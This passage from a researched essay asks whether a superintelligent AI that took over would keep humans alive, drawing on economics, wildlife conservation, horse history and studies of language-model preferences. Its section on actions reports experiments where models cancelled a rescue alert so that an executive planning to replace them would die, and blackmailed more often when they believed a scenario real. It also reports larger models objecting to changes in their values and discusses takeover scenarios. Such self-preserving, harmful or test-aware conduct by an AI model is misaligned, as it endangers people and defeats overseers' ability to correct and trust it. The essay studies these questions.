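where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each extra piece of the same fruit adds less than the one before. An extra peach then adds about 99/*p* and an extra apple about 1/*a*. The two are equal when there are 99 peaches for every apple, so this shopper gives apples 1% of any pantry, large or small.

Greenblatt meant this second sort of caring. By "slight" he means willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after finding out that one is extremely rich. The table compares the two kinds of AI using Ord's figures for the reachable universe. One AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however large, to keep people alive, and the other values their survival as much as ten galaxies. The right-hand column covers the case where both discover that the universe is a hundred times larger than they thought.

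| | 20 billion reachable galaxies | 2 trillion reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies lost by waiting a year | About 3 | About 300 |
| Most the first AI would give up | 20 | 2,000 |
| Most the second AI would give up | 10 | 10 |
| Would the first AI wait? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the second AI wait? | Yes | No |

The second AI cares about people equally in both columns, but it kills them in the larger universe because it would lose more by waiting.

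The outcome also depends on what share of its resources the AI devotes to humans. A trillionth might be enough to scan people but not to shelter them. Christiano doesn't think humans would have to die if the share were a billionth.

Greenblatt's critic thought it bizarre to expect a superintelligence to divide its care in fixed shares. The critic argued that people do this partly because they are bad at thinking about large numbers, and that an AI with the same weakness would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt replied that people also have motives that aren't about the final arrangement of matter. He thinks that even fairly committed utilitarians who grasp how big a galaxy is wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more.

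He is right that refusing to kill needn't be a miscalculation. An AI could treat killing people as something it doesn't do, as most people treat murder, without weighing lives against galaxies. But then the hope for human survival depends on the AI having a rule or scruple against killing. If the AI cares only about its picture of the ideal universe, a faint preference for humans in that picture wouldn't be enough, and the critic's argument about peaches holds.

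### How people treat wildlife

Spending on nature gives a rough check on Christiano's claim about human kindness. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* puts spending on protecting and restoring nature at $220 billion in 2023, when the world economy was worth roughly $106 trillion. That is about 0.2%, or two thousand times Christiano's millionth. The share spent out of kindness is much lower, because a lot of this money protects farmland, water supplies and coasts for people's own sake. But even if only one dollar in a thousand were spent for the animals' sake, the share would still be more than a millionth.

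The same report counted $7.3 trillion going into activities that directly harm nature, over thirty times as much. In its 2024 *Living Planet Report*, the conservation group WWF found that the wildlife populations it tracks had shrunk by an average of 73% since 1970. This figure averages the decline in each population, so it doesn't mean that 73% of all wild animals have gone. A 2019 assessment by IPBES, the international scientific panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction. People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

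Christiano says people kill cows because it meaningfully helps with some other goal, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Wild animals mostly die because people want their land, which is worth a great deal to a species with only one planet. Humans would be much less in an AI's way.

A closer comparison would be with species that people could save for a billionth of what they have, or about $100,000 a year out of the world economy. Conservationists spend more than that on many individual species, and people go to great trouble over some birds and frogs that few of them will ever see. But most of the million threatened species get nothing, even though giving each one $100,000 would take $100 billion, less than half of what people already spend on nature. Many of the neglected species are insects that nobody has named. When a species costs this little to save, people will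 save it if someone has noticed it and likes it, but otherwise they often let it disappear.

Humans would at least be hard for an AI to overlook, since they would have built it and, unlike frogs, could ask for mercy in words. The comparison with wildlife conservation is less comforting about how many humans would be kept alive and how free they would be. Conservation usually aims to keep a species going, often in a small reserve, and park rangers cull animals when there are too many. That isn't always kindness in Christiano's sense, because few animals want to be managed this way.

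### Interest and motherly care

Elon Musk has a different reason for thinking that an AI might keep people alive. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity was more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids together (Fortune, 2023), so an AI built to be as curious as possible would want people around.

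In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel granted that people are more interesting than rocks, but asked Musk why an AI wouldn't find its own robots, or whatever it could turn humans into, even more interesting. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information in how humanity might develop. He didn't expect people to stay in control of AIs vastly more intelligent than they were.

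Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that humans would have to beat every alternative, not just rocks. If an AI valued variety, it could make its robots different from one another. If it changed people to make them as interesting as possible, they might not enjoy it.

Musk's answer is a version of the logarithmic shopper argument. Someone who wants variety will give up the thousandth peach for a first apple, and there is only one humanity. This shows how a curious AI could spare people even if it found many other things more interesting. But such an AI could also try out altered humans, and once it had scanned everyone, it might be able to get the information from simulations without keeping anyone's body alive.

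Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be curious the way humans are. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* they argue that an AI needs to learn about the world but doesn't need to enjoy it. It can estimate how useful information is likely to be and investigate whenever the expected benefit exceeds the effort. It could learn from experience that odd noises and discoloured patches of soil are worth investigating, without feeling curious about them. They compare adding a sense of curiosity to such a mind with taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't help you get your shopping done.

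Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would switch to the best recipe and eat it until the end of time. An AI that investigated people in the same way could keep making them for far longer than centuries, but it would stop making each version of them once it had tested that version. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they add that an AI fond of history might keep people's brains in amber, or just a file listing where their atoms had been.

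Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, hopes developers can make AIs care for people as mothers care for their children (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI to want to stay alive and gain more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thinks most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

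In 2026, Hinton was still arguing for AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but not your mother, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). He had earlier warned that a superintelligence could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

Yudkowsky and Soares unintentionally support half of Hinton's proposal. In the same essay on curiosity, they describe an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses any other goal because changing goals would lead to fewer cubes. An AI that truly wanted people to live would refuse to give up that goal for the same reason. The difficulty for Hinton's proposal is producing such an AI in the first place. Mammals evolved maternal care over tens of millions of years because mothers without it left fewer surviving offspring, and no developer selects AIs that way.

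*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from the same website, discusses the hope that AIs will love people as children love their parents. Hinton hopes instead that AIs will be like mothers to us, but much of the argument still applies. His version relies on a more common instinct, since nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, while grown offspring care for their parents in only a few species. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to love its parents would at best produce something that resembled love during training, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. They suggest that such an AI might keep humans alive against their will, or give the last generation a comfortable old age but prevent another from being born.

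### Measuring what models value

Researchers can at least ask present AIs what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for a set of scores that would predict the answers. Their formula gives each outcome *x* an average score μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

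P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. Equal averages give 50%.

The scores fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, meaning they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

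These exchange rates come from fitting a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the score a model gave to saving *N* lives. Each rate is the number of lives in one country that scored the same as a given number in another. The pantry example uses the same logarithm. On this curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much to the score as going from a million to ten million. GPT-4o was answering isolated questions and had no budget to divide, so its answers don't show that it would give each thing it values a share of its resources.

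Critics soon found that the wording strongly affected the results. In the original question, the model chooses which of two states of the world it would prefer, but it isn't clearly told that choosing one rules out the other. One critic reran the released code and found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini chose receiving $30 over saving a person from a terminal illness 68% of the time. Its explanation suggested that it was choosing between two pieces of good news. With the options in the opposite order, it almost always chose saving the person. The paper's first author also tried the question and said the model always saved the person. The critic then reworded each option to include who would die, and GPT-4o's preferences between groups weakened.

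| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The finding about selfishness has a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the question spelled out that "you" meant an AI assistant, so it may not have interpreted "you" as an AI in the original question. The first author replied that the team had meant the questions to be about news, agreed that the models have no single set of values, and reported that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

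*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tried the simpler change of letting GPT-4o give a neutral answer. The model favoured some nationalities when its scale had no midpoint, but consistently rated all lives equally when the scale had one.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check so far of whether a model's values change with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the questions both directly and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the models' values stayed the same, but the typical exchange rate between two outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47. A model that traded ten lives for one in a news article might therefore trade four, or twenty-five, in a Reddit post. The answers changed most on subjects such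 as harm to people, fairness between groups and the model's own survival.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a 2026 replication of an earlier experiment, also found that answers depended on wording, this time in the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person to save several. It tested four OpenAI models with several wordings. GPT-4o's answers had looked different from those of OpenAI's reasoning models, but when the question no longer asked for personal advice or relied on the scenario's famous name, GPT-4o chose to save the larger number 99 to 100% of the time, as the others did. Most people would pull the lever too, but the same tendency is less reassuring in an AI that could replace a human city with billions of happier minds.

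Estimates of how models value lives become less reliable as they get more detailed. The exchange rates depend on phrasing that wouldn't be present in a real decision. The coarser result, that models prefer people to live when the test gives them a fair chance to express that preference, has held up better.

### From answers to actions

A model might also give consistent answers and then act on something else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the standard procedure with seven models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The researchers then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and the paper's subtitle describes the result as a gap between utility and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models choose which of two questions or tasks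 to do, so their choices had consequences. Models from different companies tended to like the same work, such as explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Perhaps more capable AIs will also have firmer preferences about people, but their preferences about tasks are weak evidence of that.

How AIs treat animals may be more revealing, since animals are weaker than the AI's users and can't complain. For *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues wrote a test with thousands of questions, many from Reddit, and scored whether the answers would increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed considerably between models and between animals. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues found that models usually recognised statements that discriminated against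 animals but rarely condemned them. Like many people, the models often excused harm to farm animals but refused to excuse harm to other species.

When they had to choose, the models tended to save one human over several animals. But if the researchers described an animal as having greater mental capacities than a human, the models tended to put the animal first. The researchers tentatively suggest that the preference for humans may have had more to do with intelligence than with species. If so, a superintelligence that inherited the same attitude would consider itself more deserving than any human.

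In one experiment from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models would let a person die. Each model played the AI at a fictional company, where it could read email and take actions on its own. An executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services, and the AI could cancel it, although its instructions said that cancelling was for drills and false alarms. A majority of the models tested cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

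The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived. They had given the AI a goal that the executive opposed, a threat to its existence and one convenient way of removing him. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, but only 7% when it stated that it was being tested. This makes it hard to explain the killing as a model acting out a scenario it recognised as fictional, though the models' statements may not reflect what they were responding to. It also means that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would otherwise behave.

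The executive was in the way of a goal the models had been told to pursue, and this evidence doesn't show that they wanted him dead. When asked directly, they generally prefer people to live. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, because a slight wish to keep somebody alive gave way to another goal almost as soon as the two conflicted. In his defence, the models had a lot to gain from the death in the story, while a superintelligence that had already won would gain next to nothing from killing people.

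Christiano and Soares argue about whether an AI would spare a powerless species or make itself a billionth richer. No experiment has yet offered a model anything like that choice. A test could do so in a simulated economy, but the results would be better evidence about today's models than about their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today needn't be 95% good, because it may have many reasons for behaving well, and some of them would disappear once it could do whatever it liked. People can still retrain or switch off the models in these experiments, so a model that is kind because it cares has had little occasion to act differently from one that is kind because kindness is rewarded.

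Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models objected more to having their values changed in future. If that trend continues, an AI that took power would probably try to keep the values it had by then, whether or not they included caring about people.

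## Whether humans would be useful enough to keep

An AI might keep people for their work even if it had no fondness for them, as farmers kept plough horses. The usual reason for expecting people to stay useful is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries trade. The principle applies even if AIs are better than people at everything.

### Why the better worker hires the worse one

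Suppose an AI wants circuit boards and sorted scrap metal, and it has one robot that can produce either.

| | Boards made in an hour | Crates sorted in an hour | Boards given up per crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The robot makes boards a hundred times faster than the person and sorts crates ten times faster. But the robot takes three minutes to sort a crate, and it could make five boards in that time. If the person sorts two crates in an hour, the robot has six minutes to spare and makes ten more boards. The AI therefore gains by hiring the person at any wage below ten boards an hour. The person gains from any wage above one board an hour, since that is all they could make alone. The person has a comparative advantage in sorting because they give up fewer boards per crate than the robot does.

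In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky works through a similar case, with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trading saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the other country five hours in 50. He accepts the arithmetic but denies that such trade would save people from a superintelligence.

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because he earns more by spending the time on deals. Smith expects compute, or computing power, to limit AIs as hours limit the venture capitalist. In the version he reposted in 2026, he imagines compute that could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, while a human doctor would do $200 worth. If the same compute could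 do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it for that and send the patient to the human. Smith argues that more compute wouldn't change this, because a richer world would find more uses for it and those uses would still compete.

### The field that feeds the worker

The robot example left out food. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering half of that area would supply about 40 kilowatts of electricity on average, so a robot that used two kilowatts would need a twentieth of the land that feeds one person.

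| Use of the field | Boards gained per day |
|---|---|
| Food for a person who sorts crates for eight hours | 80, minus wages |
| Power for twenty robots that make boards all day | 48,000 |
| The same, if replacing robots and panels uses up nine-tenths of the output | 4,800 |

The AI gains from trading with the person, but it would gain at least sixty times as much by taking the field. It can use comparative advantage to work out how best to use a person who is there anyway, but not to decide whether to keep the person. The same comparison applies to an AI that obeyed property law and rented its land, because it could offer thousands of boards a day for a field whose present tenant earns at most 80.

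The robot's speed is invented, but the energy figures are realistic. A field that feeds one person, whose body runs on 100 watts, could instead yield 40 kilowatts of electricity. To match the robots that the field could power, the person would have to get about four hundred times as much done per watt as a robot does. Human brains use so little power that people may still manage this in some jobs today, but it seems unlikely that they will continue to in any.

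This matters only when good land is scarce. If a nearby desert is empty, the AI can put its panels there and keep hiring the sorter. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas, who could have traded with the inhabitants but often did better by taking their land. He applies the same test to Arnault's $77. People could buy their sunlight only if they used it to produce more of what a superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if they did.

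### What happened to working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, when engines had recently replaced most of the horses in America. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* revisits the comparison and finds that horses had survived several earlier revolutions in transport. From about 1750, English canals let one horse pull fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart, and demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within about three years. But people still needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

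Anyone reasoning from that record in 1900 would have expected horses to be safe. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives the American figures for the years that followed.

| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

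The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks throughout, but this didn't help them because their work was worth less than their upkeep. Much of that upkeep was the land used to grow their feed. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that between 1880 and 1920 draft animals ate the produce of about 27% of all harvested cropland. At the peak in 1915, this came to 93 million acres that farmers could have used for other purposes.

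The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as horses disappeared, which should have made the remaining horses more affordable. But stables, vets and the farmer's time didn't get cheaper in the same way, and towns rebuilt their roads for cars, which made horses less useful there. One reader of the horse history thought people might have the same trouble. A person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues will do it less well once 99% of those colleagues are AIs, even if the person is as clever as before.

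For a long time, slaughter accounted for only a small part of the fall in the number of horses on US farms. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report, compares the yearly fall with the number killed for animal food in inspected plants. The plants accounted for 6% of the fall in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Most of the earlier decline must have come from old horses dying and farmers breeding fewer foals. A human population could dwindle the same way, without anyone being killed, if raising children cost more than parents earned.

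The number of American horses later recovered, reaching 9.2 million in 2003 according to an industry survey that Kilby quotes, but people kept them mainly for recreation rather than work. One flaw in the comparison with humans is that many people, unlike horses, own property and could live on the income from it.

### Wages and the price of land

Matthew Barnett argues that pay could fall below subsistence, the least that a person can live on, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every job a person can. Barnett starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

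*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *T*ᶜ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *T* is land or anything else in fixed supply, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which is *aY*/*L*.

For illustration, let *a* be 0.6, *b* 0.3 and *c* 0.1. If AIs multiplied the labour force by a thousand before anyone built more factories, wages would fall by 94%. If the number of factories also grew a thousandfold, wages would only halve, and technology twice as good would restore them. This is why Barnett thinks wages might hold up or rise for many years after AGI. But he doesn't think invention can go on forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops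 improving, every extra AI pushes wages down.

Measured against land, wages fall much faster. The rent on land in the same equation is *cY*/*T*, so

wage / rent = (*a* / *c*) × (*T* / *L*)

and technology has dropped out. If the labour force grows a thousandfold while the land stays the same, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however good the technology becomes. Better farming would help, but a crop that already stores 1% of its sunlight as food can improve at most a hundredfold.

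Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. If AIs could do the same jobs, those deaths would leave no shortage, and wages could fall to the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer rather than starve as wages collapse, because they would have other income.

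The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is less gloomy about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any job if it uses enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which doesn't. AIs eventually do bottleneck work of every kind, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold everything else back. The most a worker can earn is then

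wage = *v* × (compute needed to do the same work)

where *v* is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. If replacing a plumber takes compute that could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, no one will pay a plumber more than $40. In Restrepo's basic model, the economy can then grow tenfold by adding compute and the plumber will still earn $40.

Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that the world's compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would be less than one part in 10²⁶ of that. His title refers to the result that, although the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, they would not be missed in his AGI economy.

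Even so, his model implies that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if a competitive economy employs them outside the zone, their work must be worth at least as much there. This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce things. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AIs for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails. He expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that rare earth minerals could stay scarce, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

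Two papers from 2026 disagree along similar lines. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, also ties pay to compute, arguing that AI agents turn compute into work and so are never quite free. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that more automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as workers get a smaller share of output. Their proof assumes that doubling labour and capital doubles output, which Barnett denies when land is scarce, and their data come from economies whose machines still needed workers.

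*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy with fourteen workers. In this model, AIs of average human ability cut specialists' wages by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, though all fourteen people stay employed. When the AIs become much more capable, a firm can keep employing people only if it can pay them at least as much as their best alternative is worth. For a person with no other income, the wage must at least cover food.

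Smith is closer to Barnett than his title suggests. His argument needs a limit that applies to AIs but not to people. Compute could be such a limit if the obstacle is building chip plants, and he cites a rule of thumb that the cost of building a plant doubles every four years. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. Smith accepts that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He compares this to India in the late 1800s, where cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In 2026 he described his essay as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

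So the hopeful forecasts depend on someone preventing AIs from using the farmland. They also assume that employers pay wages. After a takeover, an AI could ignore the market and judge humans as farmers judged horses, by whether their work was worth the food they ate.

Some jobs need a human by definition. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, which the audience attends partly to see human performers. Sport is similar. Demand for this kind of work might outlast demand for any other human labor, but it comes from human customers. If an AI owned everything, performers would have work only if the AI liked human performances.

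### Until machines can build machines

People would be most useful to an AI at the beginning. Butler thought machines would depend on humans until they could reproduce without help, and that ability is still roughly the test of whether an AI could do without people. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations, supply the fuel and repair the lines.

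Machines already do some of this work. Mining companies run driverless haul trucks, and overhead carriers move silicon wafers around chip plants. But engineers designed those places to suit the machines, and people still do most of the repairs, which are harder to automate because every breakdown is a little different. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists people's experience of the physical world among their remaining advantages, but calls it "strictly provisional". People can also check AI's work, which is valuable to a company that could be sued for mistakes, but an AI that had taken over would not face lawsuits.

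The price of robots is unlikely to protect human workers for long. A $100,000 robot that worked sixteen hours a day for three years would cost $5.71 an hour, before power and repairs, which is below the US federal minimum wage. It is harder to say when such robots could do the job and how quickly factories could make enough of them.

Factories now use about five million industrial robots, roughly twice as many as seven years ago. Most are arms that repeat one task in one place. The world has around 3.6 billion workers, but an AI wouldn't have to replace the teachers or hairdressers among them. Suppose it needed a hundred million robots to run mines, power grids and chip plants, and started with five million that could do any manual job. If their number also doubled every seven years, it would have enough in about thirty years.

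| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to reach 100 million | Time to reach 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 years | 9 years |
| Three years | 13 years | 28 years |
| Seven years | 30 years | 66 years |

Robots can start replacing human workers only when AIs can control them well enough to do the work, which they can't yet do reliably. Thompson and colleagues think the change could be slow. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already perform, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had scored 16% by August 2025 against a human average of 62%, but models passed that average in early 2026, which weakens the example. The cost analysis is better evidence, but it describes businesses deciding whether a system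 would pay for itself, and an AI that wanted independence from people might build robots at a loss.

Tractors took decades to replace horses. A 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that some horses would always be needed for light jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1956 even the light jobs had shrunk. Csorba reports that about a third of farms still worked their animals that year, but two-thirds of those did so on fewer than ten days. The last jobs for people might likewise occupy only a few of them occasionally.

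Restrepo's model allows for a more sudden change. If compute is scarce, AIs first take over the jobs that need the least compute, and people move gradually into others. If compute is plentiful and AIs are held back by what they know how to do, a job can be automated as soon as an AI learns it. Physical work could easily follow the second pattern, because once one robot has learned to repair an electrical transformer, every robot of the same design can copy the skill.

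Dependence on human labor would also protect fewer people than it seems to, because the AI would have no direct use for most people, even at the start. A hundred million workers are a little over 1% of humanity. The AI would also need the farmers who fed them, and workers and farmers alike might be unwilling to work if it let everyone else starve.

### People as a backup

An AI that no longer needed human workers might keep some people in case its machines failed. A solar storm or a computer virus could disable every robot on Earth at once, and people might survive and restart the machines. One of Smith's readers makes a related argument that in science, people don't need to be better than AIs to catch the AIs' errors, only different from them.

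Humans kept as a backup would have to be able to restart industry after a disaster. Restarting a chip plant takes thousands of specialists and parts from all over the world. Ten thousand people whose ancestors last worked in industry two centuries ago couldn't do it, so the AI would have to keep training them for an emergency that might never come. It would also have to trust them, because people independent enough to improvise in a disaster might decide to leave the AI switched off. If the AI made them too obedient for that, they might no longer be able to improvise.

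Yudkowsky and Soares reply to proposals like this in *Its Favorite Things*, on their book's website, where they write that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI worried about solar storms could put spare robots in a shielded vault, or build machines of a different design on the Moon. Unlike humans, these machines would need no food and wouldn't decide for themselves whether to restart the AI. Once the AI had spread to other stars, no single accident could reach all of its machines.

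The reply works well if the AI has mature technology. An early AI would have less reason to trust its vault, since no robot has ever worked after being left alone for a century, while people have sustained themselves for some 300,000 years. It might keep people until its other backups had proved reliable.

Keeping humans alive would also take very little. On Greenblatt's figures, an AI that waited to shelter everyone would probably lose less than 20 trillionths of its resources. If people improved its chance of avoiding total ruin by more than that, they would be worth keeping even if the AI also had a good vault. But they might sabotage the AI or build a rival to it, and a risk of 20 trillionths would cancel the benefit. Both numbers are so small that it is hard to know which would be larger, and a wary AI could avoid the problem by relying on the vault alone.

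### How long usefulness could protect people

If robots multiply quickly once they can do manual work, AIs might need human hands for less than ten years. If robots multiply at the recent rate, AIs might need them for thirty years, or about seventy if they had to replace every worker. An economy that doubled every year would have a hundred million robots in four years, and its waste heat would ruin harvests within fifteen. After that, people could keep trading with AIs only if something other than their wages secured their land and food.

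An AI could keep people alive for decades because they were useful, but probably not for three centuries. This reason would stop applying to children sooner, because a person takes nearly twenty years to grow up. An AI that expected to need human workers for only fifteen more years would get no work from a baby born today.

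## Whether law, property and bargains could protect humans

Many retired people produce nothing that anyone would pay for, yet they live comfortably on pensions, rents and shares. They can do this as long as the law protects what they own, even if their neighbours neither love them nor want their work. If AIs upheld such laws, humans could live on their property after their work had lost its value.

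### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that sharing a law with robots matters more than what the robots value. Most of his students wanted weak, stupid robots that were easy to kill, while experts at a workshop were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed the main point. Someone choosing a country to retire to cares about prices and safety from thieves, and hardly at all about how the locals answer a survey on values. He expects the same to hold among robots far more capable than people, provided that the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Human savings would then buy a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central one.

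Hanson says little about why robots that could easily rob people would hold back. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, offers a mechanism that doesn't depend on sympathy for humans. Law works when a large group commits in advance to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. AIs that wanted to seize human property would have to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reported them. Recruits would also have to worry about being robbed next, because a majority that has robbed one minority will find it easier to rob another.

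Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the second deterrent also protects wealth. (Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.) Alaska's property is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear losing their own property next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans did no work.

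His historical evidence is Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who had any, so the collapse is weak evidence of what would happen if a majority robbed only one small group.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, so an AI that did useful work would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi answered that every AI may eventually become obsolete, so today's best model would be supporting a rule that could later be used to take its own property. He added that if AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, perhaps humans could too, especially if their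 minds were uploaded to computers.

Assadi's reply assumes that an obsolete AI would still want to keep its property. An AI that cared only about paperclips could build a more capable successor with the same goal and hand over its property. It would never need to retire, so it could support a rule against retirees without fear. Assadi's argument works better for AIs that care about their own survival or can't be sure their successors will share their goals.

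The argument from law would fail in two situations. In the first, a single AI is stronger than everyone else combined, so it needs no allies and can ignore the law. In the second, there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, and AIs might all expect the robbery to stop at humans, just as others might safely rob Alaskans if everyone believed that Alaska was a special case. The LessWrong post therefore recommends against separate laws for humans and AIs, and suggests that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, where nobody could easily say who belonged on which side.

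AIs might also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture, argues that law is valuable because people forget things, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. Assadi doubts that AIs would avoid all such problems, since they might still hide their strength from one another or be unable to prove they would keep a promise. That seems right, but AIs could solve those problems among themselves with rules that gave humans no protection.

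### Settling instead of fighting

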